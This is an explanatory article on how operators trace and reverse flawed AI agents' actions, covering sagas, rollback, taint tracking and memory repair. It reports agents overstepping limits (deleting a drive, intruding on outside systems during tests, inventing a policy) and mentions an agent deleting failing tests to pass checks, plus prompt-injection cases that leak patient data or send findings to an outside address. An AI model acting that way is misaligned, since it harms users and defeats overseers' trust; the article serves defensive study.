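# Retracting an AI agent's actions after a flaw is discovered

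## What retracting an agent's action involves

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also acts through tools, such as a payment service, a database or an email account. It can pay an invoice, change a customer's record or send a report, often with nobody checking each step. Others then act on the result. For example, a supplier may ship goods because the payment arrived, or a second agent may read the changed record and write to the customer. Any person, program or other agent that acts on what an agent did or said is a *relying party*. Retraction is the work that begins when someone discovers, after relying parties have acted, that the agent was wrong.

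The flaw may be an ordinary bug. An agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps, inverted the logic of a login check, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went out with the fault before anyone noticed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 695 documented incidents in which something went wrong between people and agents. A bad model version would spread further. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents depended on three families of models. Staufer warned in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that a safety regression in one model could cascade across hundreds of agents.

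Other flaws are in what the agent has stored or understood. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poisoned note, planted in an ordinary session, can take effect long after the attacker has left. An agent can also misread an instruction. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31. That mistake was small and easy to spot, but when a mistake stays hidden, people act on it. The *exposure window* is the time from the first faulty action until relying parties stop acting on it, so it can last for weeks after the operator (whoever runs the agent) has found the flaw and switched the agent off.

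### Stopping, revoking, withdrawing and unwinding

"Pulling" a faulty agent can mean stopping it, revoking its authority, withdrawing its outputs or undoing their effects. An operator can do any one of these without doing the others.

Stopping an agent prevents new actions, but it does not undo earlier ones. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept sending out field technicians in error while staff tried to halt it, and halting it did not call back the crews already on their way. Stopping options also vary. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four that run autonomously. They also found that some business platforms only let users stop every agent or retract the deployment.

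*Revocation* means declaring that nobody may rely on a credential, permission or output any longer. An agent's authority consists of things like passwords, access tokens and spending limits, and a token keeps working for any program that holds it after the agent has stopped. Copies also make revocation harder. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft's Copilot kept returning cached material from more than 20,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, after the owners had made them private.

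Withdrawing an output means making the same declaration about something the agent said or wrote. Cursor, which makes coding software, had a support agent that signed itself "Sam" and told customers about a one-device policy that did not exist. Customers took this for the company's position, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A single notice can withdraw a false policy, but it doesn't restore the cancelled subscriptions.

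Retracting an agent's action takes *unwinding*, which means reversing a set of linked effects. There are two ways to do this, and many cases need both. A *rollback* restores an earlier saved state, as when an administrator reloads last night's copy of a database. A *compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction notice. After a refund, both the charge and the refund stay on the statement. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses "rollback" more broadly, for any voiding or undoing of an agent's action, including a bank's reversal of a fraudulent transaction.

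*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats undoing an effect that has already occurred as a different operation from refusing a proposed action, one that needs its own authorization. Software for controlling agents sometimes lists rollback next to "pause" and "deny", as if it were just a stricter version of them. The distinction matters most for an *external effect*, a change in a system or in a person's knowledge that the agent's operator does not control. The software engineer Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that an email the wrong person has read cannot be unread. Some actions can be only partly undone. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a saved snapshot can restore an agent's files without withdrawing a notification the agent sent or software it helped to release.

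A US government order of June 2026 led to the shutdown of two AI models for every customer, without reversing anything the models had already done. Anthropic had released both on June 9: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners. On June 12, the government, which had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after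 a two-week government standoff*, reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos 5 some days earlier.

Anthropic objected at the time to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow finding. "Recalling" is a loose description, because the measures in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concern access and future requests, chiefly a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. They reversed nothing that the models had done. Code that Fable 5 had written in its first three days stayed in place, as did messages it had sent. The government was worried about who could use the models and for what, so there was no need to undo their work. Advice to customers also concerned future use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested finding every system that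 might call the models, disabling or rerouting it, and recording when access ended and what replaced it. If the flaw had spoiled the models' work, for example by making them prone to miscopy account numbers, those customers would instead have needed a list of what the models had produced for them and where it had gone since.

### The steps in order

Retraction starts with identifying the *affected set*, which is all the actions and outputs that a discovered flaw may have made wrong, along with everything that depended on them. To find it, investigators need *provenance*, a record of which inputs, agents and steps produced an output and who used it afterwards. If that record is incomplete, the search will be too, and the investigators may not know it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore measures a rollback's completeness against the dependent actions and outputs that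 the search has found, so a repair can score 100% and still miss some that it didn't find.

Anthropic ran into this in the summer of 2026, when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. Anthropic later explained that the search had missed a batch of transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only after staff found that batch in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator.

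Next, a notice has to reach the relying parties, who may not know that anything happened. The Record, a security news outlet, reported that the organizations in the Anthropic case had not detected the intrusions themselves, and that the company had yet to contact one of them when it published. Some of the people affected have never dealt with the agent or its user. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waitlist while trying out a booking system and could not put that person back.

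The people and programs that receive the notice must then act on it. For a person, this means reading the message and changing what they do. A program has to check for revocations before it acts, and its designers have to decide what happens when the check gets no answer.

When a shop's card terminal loses its connection, it can't check whether the bank has cancelled a card. If it accepts the card anyway, it *soft-fails*, or fails open: it proceeds as if nothing had been revoked, so a stolen card still works. If it refuses the card, it *hard-fails*, or fails closed, which stops the thief but also turns away honest customers until the connection returns. Web browsers face the same choice when they can't check whether a site's certificate, the credential that vouches for its identity, has been revoked. So does an agent that is about to use another agent's work and can't check whether it has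 been retracted.

The next step is to reverse the action, and success depends largely on decisions made before the fault. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache. It used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Wang and colleagues make the general point that an operation can be undone only if someone designed it to preserve what its reversal requires. Vanlightly lists the usual ways to do this, including backups that the agent cannot write to and logs that record each operation before it runs.

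The *residue* is whatever remains wrong after every available reversal. Somebody has to settle it by deciding who bears the loss, telling the people concerned, and closing claims or keeping them open. Who bears the loss also affects how carefully people behave beforehand. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that if reversals were cheap and readily available, developers and users would have less reason to supervise their agents, and the cost of their lapses would pass to whoever operates the reversal service. It suggests borrowing from insurance and charging premiums or deductibles to those who want the right to a reversal.

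### An invented example: 400 wrong payments

The following case and its rates are invented. Over four days, a company's accounting agent makes 400 equal payments to the wrong accounts. Staff then notice, stop the agent and try to get the money back.

| Step | Rate | Payments remaining | Payments lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find the wrong payments | 90% | 360 | 40 |
| The notice reaches the banks holding the money | 75% | 270 | 90 |
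| The banks act on the notice | 80% | 216 | 54 |
| The money is still in the account | 50% | 108 | 108 |

The repaired share is the product of the four rates:

found × reached × heeded × reversible = 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.27

So the company recovers 27% of its money, even though every step had a success rate of at least 50%. Each rate is conditional on the step before it. The 80%, for example, covers only payments at banks that received the notice and excludes the 90 payments at banks that did not. Because the rates multiply, improving one step may raise the total only slightly. A perfect search would raise the recovered share from 27% to 30%. If all the money were still in the accounts, the share would double to 54%.

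Of the other 292 payments, staff can keep pressing the banks over 144 and can pursue the recipients or an insurer over the 108 where the money is gone. The 40 that nobody found are harder to deal with, because the company will probably first hear of them from a supplier who is still waiting to be paid.

Suppose instead that staff notice after eight days, and that the agent has made 800 wrong payments at the same pace. They still find 90% of them, because the logs are intact. But some recipients have moved the money to other banks, so the notice now reaches only half of it. More recipients have also spent what they received, so only a quarter remains where a bank does act. With the banks' response unchanged at 80%, the repaired share is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 9%. The longer window doubled the number of errors and reduced the share that could be repaired, so the number of unrepaired payments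 rose from 292 to 728.

### What evidence exists

Few studies follow a real agent failure through all of these steps. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found 27 that offer any rollback mechanism. That count includes mechanisms that correct a stored fact, repair a half-finished task or undo an external effect such as a payment, and the last kind is the rarest. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, two showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and one showed a way for a person to challenge such an action. A single coder made these judgments, and the agents may have controls that the documents don't disclose. Wang and colleagues found no effective repair in 42 of their 695 incidents, but that figure covers only what reached the public record and doesn't show how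 often repair succeeded in the rest.

The available evidence mostly covers one or two steps at a time, and much of it comes from outside AI. Theoretical work, much of it on databases, covers which effects can be undone and what a system must record beforehand. Experiments on agents test tracing, compliance with a revocation, and undoing. Measurements of web certificates show what software does when a credential is no longer good, while figures on product recalls and retracted research show how people respond to a notice. Records of cancelled trades and returned payments show how much is recovered. Case reports describe whole episodes but give few numbers, and statutes and court rulings determine whether a reversal stands. Multiplying one rate from each field, as in the invented example, would mean little, because each rate depends on who was notified and how. A recall rate among car owners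 who received a letter, for example, is a poor guide to how a bank or a second agent would respond to a different notice.

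## Theory: which effects can be undone and what must be recorded

Most of the theory comes from databases, where a program may have to undo changes that other programs have already read. A *transaction* is a group of operations that a database treats as a single unit. When a bank moves €100 between two accounts, the withdrawal and the deposit belong to one transaction, so neither can take effect alone. A transaction either commits, which makes its effects permanent, or aborts, which undoes them.

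### From transactions to sagas

Suppose a transaction deposits €100 into an account but has not yet committed. A second transaction reads the new balance and approves a purchase. Reading that balance is a *dirty read*, because the deposit may still be undone. If the deposit aborts, the purchase was approved using money that never arrived, so the database must also abort the purchase and anything that read from it, which is called a *cascading abort*. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) defines the relation between the two transactions as an abort dependency, meaning that if the first aborts, the second must too.

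A cascade can only undo transactions that are still open. Once the purchase has committed, its effects are permanent, and the shop may have handed over the goods. A database can avoid this by making the purchase wait for the deposit to finish. Waiting doesn't help, though, if both transactions commit normally and the bank learns a week later that the deposit was a mistake. Deleting the deposit would leave a purchase that the balance could not have covered, with no record of why the database approved it. The bank has to leave both records in place and enter a correction.

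Waiting also becomes expensive when a transaction runs for a long time, because it holds on to data that shorter ones need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, which they called a saga. Each step commits on its own and has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn, that offsets it. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensations make up for the steps that did. As Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?*, a software company's glossary entry, explains, the compensations run in reverse order. If the fourth step fails, the sequence is:

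T1 → T2 → T3 → C3 → C2 → C1

T4 needs no compensation because it aborted and left no effects. The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. If T2 reserved a room and T3 sent invitations naming it, C3 should withdraw the invitations before C2 releases the room.

The drawback is that other people and programs can see T1's effects, and act on them, while the saga is still running. The compensations also have to succeed. *ACTA* includes a rule that forces one transaction to commit whenever another aborts, and Chrysanthis and Ramamritham list compensation among the rule's uses. Within a single database, an administrator can retry a compensation until it commits, but an agent that has bought something from an outside company can only ask for a refund. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip.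 To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

### Repair after late discovery

A saga starts compensating when one of its own steps fails, but a hidden flaw in an agent is discovered only after every step seems to have succeeded and other work has built on the results. Database researchers studied this situation for attacks in which a malicious transaction commits, honest transactions read what it wrote, and an administrator finds out later. Their basic tool is a dependency graph, in which one transaction depends on another if it read a value that the other wrote. Following these links forward from the malicious transaction gives the affected set. The simplest repair undoes everything in that set and reruns the honest transactions. More elaborate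 methods rearrange the history to keep more of the honest work.

Building the graph requires a record of reads. An ordinary recovery log lists what each transaction wrote, which is enough to restore the data after a crash but doesn't show which transactions later read it. An agent's log would have the same gap if it listed payments and emails but not the stored notes or web pages the agent read before acting.

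Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, extended this kind of repair to web services with different owners. Imagine a company that keeps access rights in one service and staff records in another. An attacker exploits a bug in the first to give herself write access to the second, and then alters the records. Their system, Aire, repairs such an attack in five steps:

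1. During normal operation, each service logs its requests, responses and database accesses, and keeps old versions of its data. Every request and response has an identifier, so that either side can refer to it later.
2. An administrator identifies the attacker's first request. Aire does not find it unaided.
3. Aire restores the data that the request changed. It then reruns the later requests that this data affected, leaving out the attacker's.
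4. If the rerun changes anything that the service once sent elsewhere, Aire queues a repair message for the recipient. The message can replace a past request, delete one, create one that should have happened, or replace a past response.
5. The recipient checks whether the sender has permission to ask for this repair, corrects its own data in the same way, and sends on any further messages.

The repair has no central coordinator, because there is no single party that all the services' owners trust. Services don't wait for others that are offline, because an attacker could then block the whole repair by adding her own unresponsive server to the chain. The repair works forward in time. Once the first service has a clean history up to some moment, it can recompute the next message it sent. The recipient can then clean its own history up to a later moment, and so on to the present.

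Until the last message arrives, some services show corrected data while others still show the old data. To handle this, Chandra and colleagues propose that a repair should look from outside like an ordinary change by another user. This is easy for a file that goes from a wrong value back to the right one. It is harder for a version history, because users expect old versions to stay. They suggest adding a corrected branch and keeping the faulty one visible beside it, which also preserves a record of the mistake.

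Repair messages need their own permissions, since anyone who could send them freely could rewrite past requests. If a service no longer has the credentials of the user it was acting for, it must hold its repair message until that user logs in again. Similarly, an operator who revokes all of a faulty agent's credentials prevents further harm but may lose the access needed to reverse what the agent did, unless someone else has a separate right to make repairs.

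In tests, Aire recovered from four attacks. Chandra and colleagues had constructed these themselves because they knew of no real attack that had spread between web services in this way. Adapting an existing application took fewer than 100 changed lines of server code. For Askbot, a question-and-answer site, Aire added 19–30% to processor use and 6–9 kilobytes of storage per request. This overhead seems acceptable for an agent that handles payments. The bigger obstacle is that Aire repairs only the services and clients that run it, leaving the administrator to repair the rest by hand, and most of an agent's suppliers, banks and correspondents run no such system.

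Rerunning an agent is also harder than rerunning a web application. Aire records random inputs and plays them back, so a rerun differs from the original only where the repair requires it. An operator can store a language model's answers too, but a stored answer is no use once its input has changed, and a new answer may differ in ways unrelated to the correction. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds that a replay has to start from a known state, which is difficult in open environments because text logs don't capture hidden state and the agent's changes to outside systems are irreversible.

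### What an agent's operator can restore

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into two parts. One is its context, meaning the text it has read and the conclusions it has drawn, which software can always cut back to an earlier point. The other is the state of the world, where the possibilities depend on what the agent did. They put actions into four classes:

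- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. (In computing the word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect.)
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can send a correction after a wrong email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
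- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

Zhai and colleagues mainly study users who change their minds while an agent is working. They show that when an earlier action conflicts with the user's new wishes, dealing with it adds no overhead if the action was idempotent and usually little if it was reversible. Some overhead is unavoidable if the action was compensable, and if it was irreversible, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the user. A more capable model would face the same overhead, although better tools could reduce it, for example by offering a cancellation function. The result follows directly from the definitions, so its practical value depends on whether each action is classified correctly.

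They also measure a task's "reversibility ratio" (ρ), the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. In n steps, they expect at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that are neither idempotent nor reversible. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.9, which would imply 10 such actions in 100 steps. If it spends half its steps sending email, it takes 50.

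The classes also leave out who has seen the result. Deleting a newly created file reverses its creation only if nobody opened the file first. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, deal with this by setting three conditions for exact restoration:

1. There is a full record of the prior state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is to restore that state already has the authority to write it back, without another person's help.
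3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the first condition but neither of the others. For example, a bank customer has a statement showing the balance before a mistaken transfer but can't restore that balance themselves. A shop that has published wrong prices online has the old page and the authority to restore it, but fails the third condition once a customer has seen the wrong prices. An operator can arrange the first two conditions before an agent starts work, but the third depends on other people and becomes less likely to hold as the exposure window gets longer.

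### When compensation succeeds and harm remains

Trofimov and Novikov catalog eight ways in which an agent's separate actions can each go through while the overall result is wrong.

| Anomaly | Example | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent gets no confirmation of a payment and pays again; both payments go through | An identifier that lets the payment service recognize a repeat |
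| Missing effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment went through, but it did not | A way to look up the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent issues a refund without knowing whether the payment happened | A lookup before the refund |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent calls off a trip but cannot return the ticket | A temporary hold in place of a purchase |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before managers decide, and they decide against it | A trial run, or a delay until approval |
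| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that the agent has since given up | A record of what each action depended on |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible edits of the same file | A system that makes them take turns |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

The first three arise because the agent doesn't know whether its action worked. When a payment service doesn't reply, the agent can pay again, assume success, issue a refund or give up, and any of these may be wrong. It can also wait, but then the task stays unfinished. Databases have recovery procedures that eventually establish what happened, but an outside tool may have none. An investigator who later reads the agent's log may then find "outcome unknown" next to a payment and have to ask the bank whether it went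 through.

*Phantom compensation* matters most for retraction. Suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier starts buying materials, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works and the agent's records are consistent, but the supplier still has the materials. Contaminated speculation is similar, but the surviving action is the agent's own, so the operator can find it and try to offset it. The supplier's purchase is not in the agent's log, and no compensation undoes it. The available protection is to control whether and when outsiders see the offer, which is impossible in a negotiation because the agent has to make an offer to learn the response.

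Some of these problems would shrink if tools declared how to check, hold or reverse their actions. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside services. MCP gives developers four optional yes-or-no labels for whether a tool only reads data, can destroy it, is safe to repeat, and interacts with the outside world. None describes a compensation or a way to look up an outcome. In July 2026, 74% of the tools carried at least one label, but one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools, and without it the share was 52.8%. A tool may have better safeguards than its labels indicate, since the study recorded only what the tools declared and did not run them.

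*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes software that treats everything a language model generates as a proposal and applies fixed rules to determine whether it enters a permanent log. A cancelled record stays in the log but no longer counts toward the current state. One rule is that no valid record may depend on a cancelled one. For example, if a company reserves stock and ships part of it, the software will not let an agent cancel the reservation and issue a refund unless the agent also deals with the shipments, which still count as valid.

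Another rule stops a repair from hiding the fault that prompted it. An agent that has to fix a failing program could delete the tests that fail, and every check would then pass. Chang and Geng's software therefore keeps the evidence available unless a separate check confirms that the fault is gone. They prove that their main safety rules hold, but only relative to the constraints and links that someone has declared. If nobody recorded that a shipment relied on a reservation, the software will allow an agent to cancel the reservation. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery that takes account of dependencies as an open challenge.

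Reversing effects outside the operator's own systems requires cooperation from others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues for rollback infrastructure with standard ways to request and carry out a reversal. For instance, the administrators of a channel between agents could withdraw a malicious message that hijacks each agent that reads it and spreads through that agent to others. Two users could also agree that a payment will be reversed if an independent monitor finds that one of their agents manipulated the other. But businesses may resist having to reverse transactions, because merchants can't easily predict demand if customers' agents keep undoing orders. Governments could then intervene, as the US already has by giving consumers a legal right to dispute fraudulent card charges. The proposal remains untested at that scale. It is also limited by phantom compensation, because withdrawing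 the malicious message protects only the agents that haven't read it yet.

### A graph of five items

In this invented example, an agent copies a supplier's price into a database as €12 a unit when the true price is €21. The faulty entry is item A. The agent uses A to calculate B, the cost of 100 units. C is a budget check that compares B with the €1,500 listed as available in the finance department's own system. D is a project plan that the agent drafted from B, and a manager has since rewritten its delivery schedule. E is an email to a client that includes the figure from B.

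To find the affected set, staff start with A and keep adding whatever used something already in the set:

- Start: {A}
- Add what read A: {A, B}
- Add what came from B: {A, B, C, D, E}

The log shows nothing that used C, D or E, so the search ends with all five items in the set. The finance department's figure fed into C but is not in the set, because nothing in it came from A.

| Item | Faulty version | Repair | What remains wrong |
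|---|---|---|---|
| A, price | €12 | Staff enter €21 and keep the old entry in the log | Nothing |
| B, cost | €1,200 | Staff recalculate it as €2,100 | Nothing |
| C, budget check | The order fits the budget | Staff rerun the check, and the order no longer fits | Nothing, if nobody has placed the order |
| D, edited plan | Gives the cost as €1,200 | Staff correct the cost and keep the manager's schedule | Perhaps the schedule, if the low cost influenced it |
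| E, email | Quotes €1,200 | Staff send the client a correction | The client has read the wrong figure and may have acted on it |

A rollback alone would not repair A, because it would remove the wrong price without supplying the right one. Under Chang and Geng's rule, staff can't cancel B while C, D and E still count as valid, so they have to withdraw C, D and E first, or withdraw all four together. Recalculation then goes in the opposite order, from A to B to C.

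C belongs to the set even though half of its input was sound. If the budget had been €3,000, the order would have fitted within it at either price, and the check would have been right by luck. Staff can't know whether the check was right until they rerun it.

D is the item that a simple rollback would damage. Restoring the version from before the agent's draft would also delete the manager's work. In file tests, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a whole snapshot erased later edits every time. Software can merge the two sets of changes if they affect different paragraphs, but if they affect the same line, someone has to decide what to keep. It is also worth asking the manager whether the low cost was a reason for the new schedule, because no log will show this.

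E fails the third condition for exact restoration. If the client turned down another company's bid after reading the email, a correction won't bring that bid back. The client's decision also belongs to the affected set because it depended on E, but it isn't in the operator's records, so the five items are only the part of the set that the search could find.

The effect of a gap in the log depends on where the gap is. If an employee had copied B's figure into the email by hand and the log lacked that link, the search would return four items and miss the email, which had left the company. If the link from A to B were missing, the search would return only A, and staff could correct the price and believe they had finished. A log can also be too coarse. If it recorded only that the agent read A and then produced 200 outputs that day, staff would have to check all 200 to find the four that used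 A.

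## Experiments on tracing what a flawed agent affected

In the price example, staff could trace the error because the log linked each item to its sources. Ordinary agent logs often lack those links. With conventional software, an investigator can often recover them by searching for a value, such as an account number, that the program copied unchanged. But a language model rewords, merges and reasons from what it reads, so a faulty input can change an action without leaving any matching text.

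In one test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), a web page contains a hidden instruction to work a confidential patient note into a research memo without quoting it. The memo reveals the patient's cancer and treatment in new words. In another, a planted search result says that all findings must go to an outside address before any code runs. The agent sends its findings there, though nothing it sends comes from the planted text. An agent can also save a financial forecast in one session and use it in a report three days later, so a log of the second session doesn't show where the figure came from. These cases involve attackers or leaks, but an outdated price could spread in the same ways.

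### How NeuroTaint follows an input

Security researchers have long used *taint tracking*, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through a program. In April 2026, Cai and colleagues adapted it to agents in a tool called NeuroTaint. The operator lists the tools that may bring in bad data, such as web search, and those that can cause harm, such as sending email. NeuroTaint then examines a log after the agent has finished:

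1. It builds a provenance graph, in which each node is a tool call and the links carry labels naming the original source. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the label too, and restores it if the agent retrieves the item in a later session.
2. For each potentially harmful call, it looks for *explicit* flow, meaning content from a linked source. It checks for a unique marker that it inserted into the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. Finally it compares the call with the source a few sentences at a time, because one bad paragraph barely changes the overall meaning of a long page.
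3. If it finds no such content, it tests for *implicit* influence. It replaces the source with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, it reports that the source influenced the decision.

The last step relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, and it replaces only one source at a time. If two faulty sources would each have led to the same payment, replacing either one alone would not prevent it, so the test could miss both.

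### What a recall of 0.935 leaves unfound

To test the tool, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios spread evenly across 20 agent frameworks (software for building agents). The source affected the later call in only 200 of the scenarios, although the source and the call often both appeared in the log in the other 200. They compared the tool with FIDES, an earlier system that controls how data moves between an agent's tools. FIDES treats a path from a source to a harmful call as strong evidence that the source affected the call.

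| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Affected calls found | 187 | 108 |
| Affected calls missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged calls that the source really affected. *Recall* is the share of affected calls that the tool flagged. *F1* combines the two and is low if either is low. For NeuroTaint:

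precision = 187 / (187 + 16) = 0.921

recall = 187 / (187 + 13) = 0.935

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.928

Flagging all 400 scenarios would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the F1 of FIDES. FIDES scored lower partly because it flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

If an agent had taken 400 faulty actions, a recall of 0.935 would mean missing 26 of them, though the true number would depend on how the fault had spread. NeuroTaint found all 60 cases in which the agent had copied a marker or some of the wording, but missed 7 of the 42 in which the content had been reworded several times. At that rate, it would miss about 67 of 400.

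NeuroTaint's false alarms were also concentrated in one type of scenario. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the output covers the same topic as the source without drawing on it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all of them. It flagged only two of the other 186 unaffected scenarios. An agent that spends a week on one client's accounts mostly produces outputs on the same topic, so NeuroTaint could raise far more false alarms on that agent's log than expected from its precision on TaintBench.

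The main test used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, as the agent. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. However, the benchmark also counted as misses the cases where the stronger model ignored the planted content and there was nothing to find.

### Forward from a fault, backward from a symptom

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, November 2026) uses tracing to contain a fault while a team of agents is still working. The agents exchange files and messages only through software that logs each transfer, so the record doesn't depend on their own reports. An item is *tainted* if it is the original fault, or if it used a tainted source after that source became tainted.

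Suppose a shared price file is correct until 10:00, when a faulty agent overwrites it. A second agent prepares one quote from the file at 9:30 and another at 10:15. Only the later quote is tainted, but a search that ignored time would return both. A search that accounts for time has to date the fault correctly. If the file had gone wrong at 9:00 and the search assumed 10:00, it would miss the first quote, which would also be wrong.

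Forward tracing starts from a known fault, as in the price example. In one test, an assistant controlling a lamp read a schedule with a wrong entry. When the alert came 15 seconds into its work, 15 of its 81 tasks were typically tainted. It had sent seven wrong lamp commands and would send 13 more unless stopped. Blocking the schedule then prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already stored the error in its memory. Airlock traced the error to the assistant and stopped all 13. Another agent, which had never read the schedule, carried on normally.

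The researchers also ran the same workflows on A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents work together. Canceling the faulty agent prevented further tainted effects in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read its output. Canceling every agent prevented them in all 42 runs but preserved none of the healthy work at risk. Airlock also prevented them in all 42, and it preserved a median of 83% or 100% of that work, depending on the setting. These runs used scripted programs as agents, and the alert correctly identified the source of the fault. In smart-home tests with real language models, Airlock also prevented every wrong action after the alert.

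Staff often learn of a problem from a symptom, such as a customer's complaint, and have to trace backward to its cause. In simulations, Airlock ranked the true cause first in 37% of cases and among the top three in 97%. In 36 further test runs, Airlock worked from a single symptom and always ranked the true cause second, behind the symptom itself. Zhan and colleagues still had it start from the top-ranked candidate, the symptom, and this stopped all further tainted effects in 27 runs. In the remaining nine, a faulty plan had also fed other branches of the workflow, which a forward search from the symptom could not reach. Investigators therefore need to trace back to the cause and then forward along every branch.

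### Repairing an agent's memory

Stopping the lamp commands did not correct the assistant's memory, and after a late alert it answered none of its users' questions correctly. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, address this problem with a method published in August, which they call dependency-guided rollback repair. Someone first has to identify the faulty memories. The method then has five stages:

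1. It builds a graph from the agent's records, linking memories to the claims, plans, tool calls and answers that used them.
2. It traces forward from each faulty memory. A step that merely came later doesn't count as affected.
3. It checks whether each affected item has independent support.
4. It deletes the faulty memories, disables unsupported memories derived from them, and selects the steps that the agent must redo to correct its latest answer.
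5. It reruns those steps and reuses the rest.

The check for support matters because a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A claim may also draw on a faulty memory but remain justified because a sound tool result supports it. The repair method keeps a claim or plan if at least one of its direct sources, other than the user's request, lies outside the affected set. This test is lenient, since a plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives even if a sound source supports only the destination.

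Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases of shopping, travel booking and customer support, using GPT-4o. Each case contained at least one memory that was poisoned, outdated, taken from another user or distorted by summarizing. The researchers checked whether the agent's answer was right after the repair, and whether it was still right when they repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

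| Method | Right after repair | Still right when repeated | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 128 | 94 | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, without the support check | 132 | 97 | 98.6% | 6.5 |
| The same, rerunning most steps | 126 | 117 | 100% | 24.0 |
| A language model judges what to repair | 116 | 102 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Erasing all memory | 61 | 49 | 0% | 4.0 |

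Dependency-guided repair initially corrected more answers than the language-model judge (85.3% against 77.3%), but 26.6% of its corrections failed on repetition, compared with 12.1% of the judge's, so the judge produced more lasting repairs. Outdated memories were the main weakness, with 78% of those corrections failing. The judge also identified the claims affected by the fault more accurately, with an F1 of 0.946 against 0.566.

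The methods ranked differently on 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, most of which contained several faults. The dependency-guided method corrected 68% of answers in these cases, the next best method 54%, and the judge 26%. In the first set of cases, the support check approved 141 of the 143 memories derived from faulty ones, and the method disabled none. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the method removes errors that have spread from one memory to another.

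### Tracing too much and too little

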